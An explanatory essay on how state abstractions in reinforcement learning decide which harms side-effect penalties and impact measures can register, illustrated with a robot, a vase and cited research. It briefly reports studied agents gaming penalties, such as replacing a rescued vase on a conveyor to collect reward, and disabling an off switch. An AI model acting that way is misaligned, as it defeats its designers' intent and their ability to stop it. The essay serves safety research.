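# How the choice of state abstraction decides what AI safety methods count as harm

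## What a state abstraction is and how it can hide harm

In artificial intelligence, a state abstraction is a rule that replaces a detailed state of the world with a simpler description, so that some different states are treated as the same. Robots, game-playing programs and driverless cars depend on such rules because the world holds far more detail than a computer can use. AI safety methods depend on them too. A penalty on side effects, or a monitor that raises alarms, relies on a description of what happened, so a harm missing from that description leads to no penalty or alarm.

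### States, features and descriptions

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its standard model of the world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines an MDP by its states (the possible configurations of the world), its actions, the reward for each step from one state to another, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each other state. The definition also includes the probability of starting in each state and a discount factor, a number at least 0 and less than 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next. A textbook example is a four-by-three grid with one cell walled off. It has eleven states and four moves,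 with a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner, −1 for stepping into the cell just below it, and 0 everywhere else.

A state in that grid is only a position. Larger problems usually need a list of values, and Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, treat a state as the values of n features. A feature is one measurable property, such as a temperature or whether a vase is intact. The features come from an ontology, the set of things, properties and categories that a system or person uses to describe the world. Goals also depend on the ontology. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose job is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature means the movement of atoms. If the agent is given a quantum model of physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects,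 it is no longer obvious what the goal refers to.

A state abstraction is a function, usually written φ, that maps each state s to a description φ(s). The set of descriptions is typically much smaller than the set of states (Abel, 2019, *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*). If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the function merges the states s₁ and s₂.

Changing how states are described can alter the distances between them even if no states are merged. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) labels the five cells of a U-shaped corridor first with the numbers 1 to 5, then with map coordinates. Each cell has its own label either way, so this change of coordinates loses no information. But the two ends of the corridor are four apart by number, which is also how many steps it takes to walk between them, and only two apart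 on the map. A method that relies on distance can therefore go wrong even when the description is lossless.

Abstractions can also differ in how much they merge. Vereecken and colleagues call one abstraction finer than another, and the other coarser, if the second merges every pair of states that the first merges. For a hiker walking back to camp, a fine description distinguishes standing five paces north of the bridge from standing four paces north of it. A coarse one has only six places, including the bridge and the camp, and is more useful for planning the route. Some descriptions can't be ranked this way. If one records only the weather and another records only the hiker's position, neither is finer, because each omits something the other records.

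The hiker comes from *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, where a state abstraction "determines which changes to the environment count as substantive". Clouds shift and a bird flies past, and on the coarse map nothing has happened. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the same treatment to a simulated car, which can ignore the colour of buildings but needs the movements of pedestrians. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, have a robot washing dishes. It can group its observations by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and leave out the kitchen wallpaper. (The strict form of this grouping, bisimulation, merges states only if they promise the same rewards and the same futures.)

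Now suppose the steam from the sink peels the wallpaper off the wall.

### Harm that occurs and harm that registers

The kitchen is in the same state as before for the purpose of washing dishes, but it has changed for the people who live there. Registered harm is a change that a particular safety method scores, penalises or flags as harmful. Actual harm is damage to people and the things they care about, whether or not any method registers it.

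*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives examples of the gap. A driverless car that yields to pedestrians and follows the traffic rules may still drive through a puddle at speed and soak people nearby, which is the optimal action if the car is minimising travel time. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider some incompleteness inevitable in any model of the open world, so more careful design would reduce such cases but not eliminate them.

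The mismatch can also make a system too cautious. Driverless cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The system detected the risk of a collision but lacked information a human driver would have had, that edging forward startles the birds. The developers later added that information.

### Why merged states get equal scores

When an abstraction merges a harmful state with a harmless one, the two states have the same description. Any method that scores states only from their descriptions must therefore give both the same score.

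1. The method's score for a state s is g(φ(s)).
2. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then g(φ(s₁)) = g(φ(s₂)), so s₁ and s₂ get the same score.

The argument holds for any g, whether it is a handwritten penalty or a large neural network, so training g on more data or replacing it with a more sophisticated function doesn't change the result. De Blanc builds scores in this form, carrying a utility function over to a new ontology by composing it with a map back to the old one. The same restriction applies to actions. In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent with an abstraction can use only policies that behave identically in all the states the abstraction merges.

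Memory can sometimes recover a distinction that the abstraction removes. Vereecken and colleagues describe a five-state example in which a first action, a or b, leads to one of two different states, which the abstraction then merges. From there, action a earns a reward of 0 if the first action was a, and 1 if it was b. To tell the two cases apart, a program has to remember its first action, because the current description is the same in both. The proof still holds, but φ has to cover everything the method receives, including stored history. If someone instead builds a smaller MDP on the merged states, its reward for action a in the merged state will be a weighted average of the two original rewards. With equal weights that is 0.5, which neither original state ever gives.

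Suppose a monitor that receives a description d raises an alarm with probability p, where p may be 0 or 1. Harmful and harmless cases that share d give the monitor the same input, so it flags both with probability p.

Suppose 1,000 cases share a description, and 100 of them are harmful and 900 harmless. Flagging the whole group catches all 100 harms but raises 900 false alarms. Flagging none of it raises no false alarms but misses all 100 harms. If the detector flags each case at random with probability p, the expected number of errors is 100(1 − p) misses plus 900p false alarms, or 100 + 800p in total. At p = 0.5, it catches about 50 harms and raises about 450 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that are real is still one in ten. A designer who counts all errors equally will therefore choose p = 0 and miss every harm in the group. Flagging is the better choice only if a miss is more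 than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Overall accuracy can hide this. If the thousand cases belong to a test of 100,000 and the detector makes no other mistakes, it is still 99.9 per cent accurate when it flags none of them. A further feature would help. Suppose it splits the group in two, with 95 harmful and 45 harmless cases on one side and 5 harmful and 855 harmless on the other. Flagging only the first side produces 45 false alarms and 5 misses, which no choice of p could achieve without the feature.

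Engineers who mathematically verify the safety of machines deliberately accept false alarms to avoid missing real dangers. They group the machine's possible states into a finite number of cells and build a simplified model that allows every path the real machine could take, plus some it could not. As *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) sets out, if no path in the model enters an unsafe state, then no real path does either. So merging states need not hide harm if the model is built cautiously enough. But if all states go into one cell, the model allows every conceivable path, and engineers cannot use it to certify anything. The procedure in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) therefore includes a step for finding spurious behaviours, which exist only in the model, and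 removing them by dividing the states more finely. Even then, the guarantee covers only the dangers that someone wrote into the safety specification.

### Merging, weighting and labelling

That last limit shows that merging is not the only way a description can hide harm. There are two others, and each of the three needs a different fix.

A state abstraction fails by merging when it gives harmful and harmless states the same description. For example, the dishwashing robot's record of the kitchen is the same whether the wallpaper is on the wall or on the floor.

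In weighting, the state description includes the difference, but the score gives it too little weight. Naiff and Goel (2023) relay an extreme example in *Low-impact agency*, in which an AI finds that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would count as trivial in comparison.

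Labelling fails when a difference can be measured but no category, test or rule treats it as harm. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, a robot observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are unwelcome.

Fixing merging requires more information, such as another sensor, another feature, or a finer division of states. Reweighting can't separate merged states, because they share a description and the distance from a description to itself is zero under any measure. Labeling the shared description "harmful" brings back the 900 false alarms.

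A state description can include a harm and still give it too little weight if change is averaged across features. Suppose a description has 1,000 features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and one of them records whether anyone is hurt. An injury moves that feature from 0 to 1, for an average change of 0.001. A harmless drift of 0.002 in every other feature gives an average of almost 0.002, nearly twice the injury's score. Adding features makes this worse, because the injury is averaged over a longer list. Fixing the weighting requires a different measure, such as scoring by the largest single change, an option that Naiff and Goel mention for impact measures (penalties on how much an agent changes the world). The injury then scores 1 and the drift 0.002, but any trivial feature that flips from 0 to 1 scores as high as the injury.

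To label a scratch, the robot needs a new category, which a person usually has to supply. A sharper camera would only give it a better picture of a scratch it already detects. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, if an outside authority provides feedback, the robot may only need to observe the conditions that lead to the damage. A robot that has to work out for itself which changes are unwelcome needs much broader knowledge of the world.

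### Why nobody keeps every detail

Computation is the first obstacle to avoiding hidden harm by keeping every state separate. The running example in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* is a vehicle whose state is just three numbers, two for position and one for heading. Dividing each number into 100 intervals gives a million cells, and dividing each into 1,000 gives a billion. The number of combinations also multiplies with each added feature, so thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* describes the trade-off: a finer partition represents the system more accurately, but calculations on it become heavier and eventually intractable.

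Data is also limited. A program that learns from experience needs examples of each description it distinguishes, and finer descriptions leave fewer examples of each. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a trade-off between two errors. A finer abstraction can in principle come closer to the truth, but estimates based on it are less accurate when the sample is limited. Echchahed and Castro similarly say that too much information in a learned description slows learning, while too little makes the best behaviour unattainable.

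Even with unlimited computing power and data, comparing worlds in full detail would not reveal harm, because every action changes countless microscopic details. The forum post *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives the example that if a garden plant had been of another species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) work out how this affects a safety method that compares the possible worlds where an AI is switched on with those where it never started. In full detail, no world belongs to both sets, because each world either contains the running AI or does not. The two sets therefore differ completely whether the AI filters some spam or wipes out humanity, so the comparison cannot distinguish these outcomes.

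They get around this by using a deliberately coarser description. They sort possible worlds by the values of a great many variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat worlds with the same values as equivalent. Someone still has to choose the variables. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, which considers the same approach, warns against both grouping together worlds that people would find very different and separating worlds that they would consider practically identical.

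## One room under the standard abstractions of reinforcement learning

Choosing variables by hand takes judgement. A standard alternative in reinforcement learning is to keep the variables that affect the reward and merge states that differ only in the others. A room with one vase has few enough states to show what this rule does to each one.

### The room and its six states

A robot moves between three places, A, B and C. At each step it earns points for its current location (0 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C) and then chooses to go to A, B or C. Choosing its current location means staying put. Every move takes one step and always succeeds. A vase stands on the direct path between A and C, and the robot permanently breaks it by walking that path in either direction. The paths to and from B are clear.

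Three places and two conditions of the vase make six states: A-intact, A-broken and so on. The reward depends on the place alone.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that stays at C collects 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 and so on, for a total of 20. Starting at B and going to C gives 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. From A, the direct path gives 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the detour through B gives 0 + 0.9 × 19 = 17.1. Under the best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state), a robot at A therefore goes straight through the vase, because the detour that spares it earns 0.9 points less. All these totals are the same if the vase is already broken.

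### Bisimulation leaves three groups

A bisimulation sorts states into groups that meet two conditions. If s₁ and s₂ are in the same group, then for every action a:

1. R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), so the action earns the same reward in both states.
2. P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every group G, where P(G | s, a) is the total probability that the action leads to some state in G.

The second condition refers to the groups it helps define, so in practice one proposes a grouping and checks it. Suppose we group the room's states by place. A-intact and A-broken both give a reward of 0. Going to C leads to C-broken from either state. Going to B leads from A-intact to B-intact and from A-broken to B-broken, which satisfies the condition because B-intact and B-broken are in the same group. The remaining moves work the same way. No coarser grouping passes, because A, B and C give different rewards. The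 coarsest bisimulation therefore has three groups, each of which merges an intact state with a broken one, so no score that uses only the three descriptions can depend on the vase.

Keeping all six states apart also passes the test. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that any grouping that separates every state does. In this room, no intermediate grouping passes. If C-intact and C-broken are in different groups, then going to C takes B-intact and B-broken to different groups, so B has to split as well, and then so does A. Bisimulation allows dropping the vase but does not require it, and the vase disappears only because designers want the fewest groups. Likewise, the training objective of the paper's own learning method does not penalise keeping surplus information, and the pressure to discard it comes from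 the limited capacity of the learned description.

In this example, an abstraction over histories can still leave out what happened to the vase. Freed and colleagues define bisimulation over whole histories of observations and actions, because their agents see only part of the world. One robot's history may include the crash and another's the walk through B. If both robots are now at C, every course of action gives them the same rewards, so the two histories can share a group.

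### Five abstractions, from fine to coarse

Bisimulation is the strictest of the five state-merging rules that Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman set out in a 2006 paper. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* defines the rules formally. The other four use totals of future reward instead of the room's step-by-step behaviour. Qπ(s, a), or "Q-pi", is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. Q*(s, a), or "Q-star", is the same quantity when every later action is the best available. For a robot at A, the Q-star values of going to A, B and C are 16.2, 17.1 and 18.

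In the room as described, all the rules except the last give the same result. More of them differ if the owner deducts one point whenever the robot walks from C to A past an already broken vase. Under the best policy, the robot stays at C, so it never takes that walk.

| What merged states must share | Groups in the room | Groups with the one-point deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the reward of every action and its chances of leading to each group | 3 | 6 |
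| Q-pi: the value of every action under every policy | 3, if policies ignore the vase | 6 |
| Q-star: the value of every action, acting optimally afterwards | 3 | 4 |
| Best action and its value | 3 | 3 |
| Best action only | 1 | 1 |

In the original room, the Q-star values depend only on the place, so the Q-star rule produces the same three groups as bisimulation. The best action from every state is to go to C, but its value is 18, 19 or 20, so the fourth rule also produces three groups. The fifth rule puts all six states in one group.

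With the deduction, the model rule keeps all six states apart, because the difference at C spreads back through the moves that lead there. Q-star splits only C, where the value of walking to A is 18.2 with the vase intact and 17.2 with it broken. The best action and its value are unaffected, so the fourth rule still merges the intact and broken states. If the robot might make mistakes, a designer would want information about what follows from a bad action, but the coarser rules drop it first. Walsh and colleagues give a similar case, a grid in which each state has two coordinates plus a colour and a counter. Their Q-star abstraction keeps the colour and both coordinates, the fourth rule keeps only the coordinates, and the fifth keeps only one coordinate.

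The 2006 paper orders the five rules from fine to coarse, as in the table, so that any abstraction that satisfies one rule also satisfies the ones below it. For Q-pi, this depends on which policies are allowed. One possible policy goes to C while the vase is intact and to A once it is broken. Staying for one step and then following this policy is worth 20 at C-intact and 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 at C-broken. If "every policy" includes this one, Q-pi keeps all six states apart, and the three-group model abstraction does not satisfy it. The ordering holds in the room if the policies must choose the same action in states that merge. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) attaches a similar condition to a policy-based measure of distance between states, which filters out irrelevant noise if the policy does not react to it.

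Merging all the states into one group leaves a planner unable to distinguish good actions from bad ones. If it weights the six states equally, it calculates an average reward of 1 point per step for every action. Each action then has a value of 10, so going to A looks as good as going to C. The policy "always go to C" is still available, but nothing in the calculation favors it. This is why Walsh and colleagues report that planning with any of the first four abstractions gives a policy that is optimal in the full problem, while planning with the fifth may not. Planning with the three-group description does give an optimal policy. A robot that follows it earns 18 points from A, the maximum possible, and breaks the vase on the way.

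### What the value-loss bounds guarantee

Exact equality is rare outside toy rooms, so designers often merge states that are merely similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, work out how much reward this can cost. Their abstractions merge two states only if some chosen quantity differs by at most ε for every action. They then find the best policy for the merged problem, apply it in the original one and compare it with the true optimum. For every starting state, the loss is at most 2εη, where η depends on the quantity:

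- for Q-star values, η = 1/(1 − γ)²;
- for the model (rewards and transition probabilities), η = (1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³;
- for Boltzmann weights, which turn Q-star values into probabilities by taking exponentials, η = (|A|/(1 − γ) + εk + k)/(1 − γ)²;
- for multinomial weights, which use each action's share of the summed Q-star values, η = (|A|/(1 − γ) + k)/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, |S| the number of original states and |A| the number of actions. The totals used to compute the weights differ by at most kε between merged states, where k is a constant.

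Merging states whose Q-values differ by at most ε can put the merged problem's Q-values off by up to ε/(1 − γ). The planner may overrate a poor action and underrate the best one by that much each, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Repeating such choices at every later step, with discounting, multiplies the maximum loss by another 1/(1 − γ), which gives the Q-star bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)².

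Abel and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the room's 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the largest possible total is 10 and the Q-star bound is 200ε. This bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05, because no policy can lose more than 10. For the model bound, η is 5.5/0.001 = 5,500, so the bound is 11,000ε and becomes uninformative at an ε of about 0.0009. These are worst-case figures and can be very loose. For example, merging A with B requires an ε of 0.5 and gives a Q-star bound of 100, but the actual loss is zero because the robot should go to C from both.

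For merging intact with broken, ε is 0, and so is the guaranteed loss. The guarantee is correct because it compares two totals of task reward, and the vase contributes to neither. If anything, the comparison favors breaking the vase, since a robot that goes round by B loses 0.9 points in the room's original units and one that breaks the vase loses none.

Suppose the designer adds the vase to the reward, with a bonus of 0.001 points for every step it is intact. Over an unlimited future the bonus adds up to at most 0.01, so no Q-star value differs by more than that between an intact state and its broken counterpart. An abstraction with ε = 0.01 may therefore merge them again. The Q-star bound then limits the loss to 2 points out of about 20 (the loss scales with ε, so the bound can be applied in the room's own units). If the states are merged, the description no longer records whether the vase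 is intact, and a later method that gives the vase more weight can't recover that information. Even with all six states kept apart, the bonus has to exceed 0.1 points a step before the best route from A goes through B.

### Making the vase reappear

The obvious fix is to require merged states to match on something besides the reward. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) gives each state a set of labels from a fixed list. Its definition of bisimulation keeps the condition on transitions and lets the user require equal rewards, equal labels or both.

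If "broken" is the only label, the room's states can be grouped in three ways, depending on what must be equal within a group. Requiring equal rewards gives the familiar three groups, and requiring equal labels as well gives six. Requiring only equal labels gives four. A-intact, B-intact and C-intact stay separate because different moves from each would break the vase, while the three broken states merge because the robot can no longer change the label. This four-group abstraction keeps exactly the distinctions needed to protect the vase, but it is useless for collecting points.

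*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalizes the model abstraction by replacing the reward with an observation function. States can be merged only if they have the same observation and the same probability of moving to each group of merged states. The abstraction omits the vase if the observation is only the number of points, but keeps it if the observation also includes the state of the vase.

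Several reward functions can serve the same purpose as a label. Suppose the robot also has a second job that gives it one point for every step the vase is intact. A grouping that preserves both rewards must keep all six states separate. Walsh and colleagues use a similar rule to carry abstractions over to new tasks. They solve a sample of tasks, find which features matter in each, and keep any feature that mattered in at least one. They warn that the retained features may be insufficient if the sample is small or the new task is unusual. The rule still drops the vase if it affects none of the sampled rewards.

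Labelling the vase does not yet protect it. The six-state robot still earns most by taking the direct path, so the problem has moved from merging to labelling, in the sense that no rule yet treats the break as harm. The framework of Delgrange and colleagues also supports such rules. One is to reach a chosen destination without first entering a state labelled "broken". The destination here has to be C with the vase intact, which needs a label of its own, because the rule checks only the states before arrival and the direct path breaks the vase on the same step that reaches C. The route through B then satisfies the rule every time and the direct path never does. The three-group description cannot even express the rule. (A penalty on making states unreachable needs the split as well, since on the three-group description every place remains reachable after the crash.)

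Delgrange and colleagues also bound the error for rules like this one. They learn a small model of the environment and compare the discounted probability of satisfying the rule in the model with the probability in the environment itself. Averaged over the states and actions that occur under the policy, the difference is at most γL/(1 − γ), where L measures how badly the model predicts the next group. With γ = 0.9 and L = 0.01, the bound is 0.09. Unlike the bounds of Abel and colleagues, this one concerns the labelled event and does not depend on errors in predicting reward.

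A small average can still include a large difference in a rare state. For two states with the same description, the bound is multiplied by 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of time the policy spends in each. If the robot spends one step in 10,000 in one of them, the multiplier exceeds 10,000 and a bound of 0.09 rises above 900, which is useless because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

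All of this depends on the list of labels. Delgrange and colleagues assume that the labelling function is known, and they reserve one bit of each learned description for each label. The program copies the label into its bit, so training can't remove it. But a person has to think of "broken vase" beforehand, and there has to be some way to detect one. If the robot also scratches the floor along the path through B, the description with the vase label merges scratched and unscratched floors, just as the original description merged broken and intact vases.

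### Why current methods still go by reward

Twenty years after the five rules, new methods still use mainly reward to determine what matters. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) treats abstraction as compression. Its method looks for a description that carries few bits about the original state and action but causes little distortion, and the parameter β sets the weight of distortion relative to bits. The distortion between two state-action pairs is the difference in their rewards plus γ times a distance between their distributions over next states.

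That second distance needs a measure of how different two next states are. One version Rosas discusses defines this measure by applying the same formula repeatedly, so that a distance of zero picks out bisimilar states. In the room, states that differ only in whether the vase is intact or broken are then at distance zero. If the six states are equally likely, telling them all apart takes about 2.58 bits, while telling three groups apart takes about 1.58. Merging the intact and broken states saves one bit without adding distortion, so the abstraction drops the vase at every setting of β. Another version Rosas discusses counts any two different next states as one unit apart. Staying at C with the vase intact then differs from staying there with it broken by 0.9, so ignoring the vase adds distortion. Ignoring a passing cloud would also add distortion if the state included clouds, because this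 version guards against errors in every value function up to a certain size, including functions nobody holds.

In return, Rosas's method can work with far fewer state-action pairs. It starts with a coarse description and refines it once the error from incomplete learning falls to the level of the error from the abstraction. In Taxi, a standard test in which an agent picks up and delivers a passenger, the method reached optimal performance with an effective 15.9 per cent of the 3,006 state-action pairs. In DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key before it can open a door, it used 13.3 per cent of 1,165. Exact state bisimulation achieved no compression in either test. Rosas explains that bisimulation preserves all information about value, whereas the new criterion permits errors that may make no difference to the best policy, so it can drop even some details that affect the reward.

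Freed and colleagues address a different problem. Many learning programs build a model of the world by reconstructing camera images, so they are trained to reproduce the leaves on roadside trees as faithfully as the traffic lights. Their method instead requires the learned description to contain enough information to predict the reward and the next description. They tested it on six simulated control tasks with videos playing in the background, shifting cameras and changing body colours. The method scored 701 on average, against 417 for the same architecture trained to reconstruct images. Reconstruction did better on one of the six tasks, a walking robot.

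They also tested what the descriptions had retained, using a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of photographed rooms. For individual frames, they found the frames from other episodes with the most similar descriptions. With their method, 8 per cent of these matches showed the same room, compared with 41 per cent for DreamerV3, a leading program that learns by reconstruction. DreamerV3 performed about equally well on the task but needed roughly three times as many learned parameters.

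Reward-based abstraction helps the program by reserving its limited capacity for things that affect the task and by letting what it learns in one setting carry over to another with different scenery. In one of the six tasks, an arm has to reach a randomly placed target, and Freed and colleagues suggest that rival methods struggled because they focus on what the agent's actions influence. The arm cannot influence the target, even though the target determines the reward. A method that retains whatever the agent controls would be more likely to keep a vase, which the robot can change but which does not affect the reward.

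It is less certain how much of the gain comes from measuring similarity by reward. Luo and colleagues compared five methods that learn bisimulation-like distances with simpler baselines across 370 task configurations. When they isolated the part of training that learns the distances, its benefit was marginal. DeepMDP, one of the strong baselines, doesn't learn such distances, but it does learn to predict rewards and its own description of the next state. The result is therefore stronger evidence against learning these distances than against using reward to decide what to keep.

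Luo and colleagues define irrelevant noise as something that changes independently of the agent's actions and has no effect on the reward. Background videos fit that definition, so an agent loses nothing by discarding them. The vase also has no effect on the reward, but it does not fit the definition because the robot's own movements break it. Tests with video backgrounds give a full score for ignoring surroundings that contain nothing the agent could damage.

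Freed and colleagues list their method's dependence on a single reward function as a limitation. Information that one task does not need may be essential for another, and when the reward changes, the program has to learn its description again. An owner who decides after training that the vase matters can't simply add a penalty for breaking it, because the three-group description doesn't record whether the vase is broken.

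## How impact measures score a broken vase

Impact measures penalise change in general, so designers can use them to protect things like the vase without having to name them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(s, a) − β × d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward, s′ is the state the agent ends up in, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a well-chosen β, a robot crossing a room goes around a vase because the shortcut would add less reward than the penalty removes, while a robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs because the task reward exceeds the penalty. But d compares descriptions of the states, so the penalty for a broken vase depends on what those descriptions include.

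### Counting changes

The simplest measure counts the features that differ from the baseline. In the three-place room, walking straight from A to C changes two features (the robot's place and the condition of the vase), while going through B changes only the robot's place. Counting works there because the robot can do nothing to the vase except break it. If the robot can also carry the vase to another stand, carrying and smashing each change one feature of the vase, so the measure penalizes them equally, even though the owner can undo only the carrying. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) make the same criticism in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, noting that a penalty on state change treats moving a box like wedging it permanently in a corner.

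Some methods still count changes. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables and penalises them for disturbing the others. The penalty is a weighted distance between the first state and the current one. Each variable's weight is a constant λ divided by the largest change that variable can undergo, so no variable contributes more than λ, however wide its range. The score still depends on how many variables describe each object. Because the distance is a square root of summed squares, a vase recorded as ten pieces that all change fully incurs √10 (about 3.2) times the penalty of a vase recorded as one yes-or-no variable.

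### Counting lost options

Krakovna and colleagues count the states that an action puts out of reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ = 1 the number of steps no longer matters, and R is the highest achievable probability of ever getting to y. Relative reachability then compares the current state s with the baseline b:

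d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each state x in the description, the formula measures how much harder x has become to reach, counting zero if x has become easier. It then averages these amounts over all |S| states.

The choice of baseline can give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the state the agent started in, the penalty also covers changes made by other people. In one of the paper's test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person, and an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. The baseline can instead be a world in which the agent never did anything. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the comparison world. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that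 one step, and follow both branches forward so that delayed breakages count.

Even comparing an action with doing nothing can miss harm. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing for a moment. The measure therefore doesn't penalize the car for spilling coffee inside, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

In the room, doing nothing means standing still at A with the vase intact, from where the robot can reach all six states, including the broken ones. After walking straight to C, it can reach only the three broken states, so three of the six reachabilities fall from 1 to 0 and the score is 3/6 = 0.5. Going to B scores 0 because all six states remain reachable. With γᵣ = 0.99, which Krakovna and colleagues also test, a harmless move receives a small penalty because it puts some states a step further away. The step to B then scores about 0.005, and breaking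 the vase scores about 0.495.

### One break, five descriptions

Suppose the robot can also carry the intact vase between ten stands, all on the direct path, and push the shards of a broken vase into ten arrangements. The room and the robot are now fixed, and only the description of the state varies. The detour earns 0.9 points less than the direct path, and the last column of the table gives the penalty strength β above which the robot takes the detour.

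| Recorded besides the robot's place | States | States lost | Score (γᵣ = 1) | β must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the vase is broken | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Whether it is broken, and how the shards lie | 33 | 3 | 0.09 | 9.9 |
| Whether it is broken, and which stand an intact vase is on | 33 | 30 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Whether it is broken, the shards and the stand | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
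| Nothing about the vase | 3 | 0 | 0 | no value works |

The second row has three places and eleven conditions of the vase, one intact and ten broken, which makes 33 states. Breaking the vase makes the three intact states unreachable, so the score is 3/33, or about 0.09. The third row has ten intact conditions and one broken, so the same break makes 30 of the 33 states unreachable, and the score is about 0.91. In general, with m intact conditions and n broken ones, the score is m/(m + n). With one intact condition and 99 arrangements of the shards, the score would be 0.01.

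If the designer sets β = 5 with the six-state description, the penalty for breaking the vase is 2.5 points, which is enough to make the robot avoid it. If a better camera then adds the shards to the description, the penalty falls to 0.45 and the robot goes back to walking through the vase. The finer description still separates every state that the coarser one separated, so this failure comes from weighting, whereas the failure in the last row comes from merging states.

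The designer could raise β again. Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty and each test world, trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that performed best. They measured performance with a function that represents what the designer really wants and that the agent cannot see. That is reasonable in a test world, but outside one, somebody would have to know what counts as harm before tuning the penalty that is supposed to detect it.

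A single β also can't correct the balance between two harms. In a room that also has a sand tray, the robot can draw any of ten patterns in the sand or shut the lid permanently. If the description records the place, whether the vase is broken, and either the pattern or "shut", there are 3 × 2 × 11 = 66 states. Breaking the vase loses 33 of them and scores 0.5. Shutting the tray loses 60 and scores 0.91. Under any β, the penalty for shutting the tray is nearly twice the penalty for breaking the vase.

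Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to reflect the size of the damage. An older measure, unreachability, measures only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, so one broken vase and a hundred broken vases both get the maximum penalty of 1. In their box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either sideways or into a corner, and both moves are irreversible. The agent always pushed the box into the corner under unreachability, but behaved near-optimally under relative reachability, which penalises the corner move more because it rules out more states.

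The improvement has limits, though. With a hundred vases, each recorded as intact or broken, breaking one rules out half of all states and scores 0.5. Breaking all hundred rules out every state except those in which all are broken, and scores slightly below 1. So the first vase adds more to the score than the other 99 together. Unreachability scores the single break as 1 under every description in the table that records whether the vase is broken. That score doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

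People value some states much more than others, so the paper suggests giving each state in the sum its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback. This could correct the score for the sand tray, but the robot would then depend on people to say which states matter.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the list of states with a list of goals. The designer picks n auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. Turner and colleagues define the agent's reward as

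R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is doing nothing and Qᵢ is the Q-star value (the best achievable discounted total) for auxiliary reward i. Like β, λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues found this useful when they tested the inaction baseline in a world with an off switch. Agents disabled the switch when penalised only for losses, but not when penalised for any difference. The researchers add that penalising gains can also hinder changes people would like.

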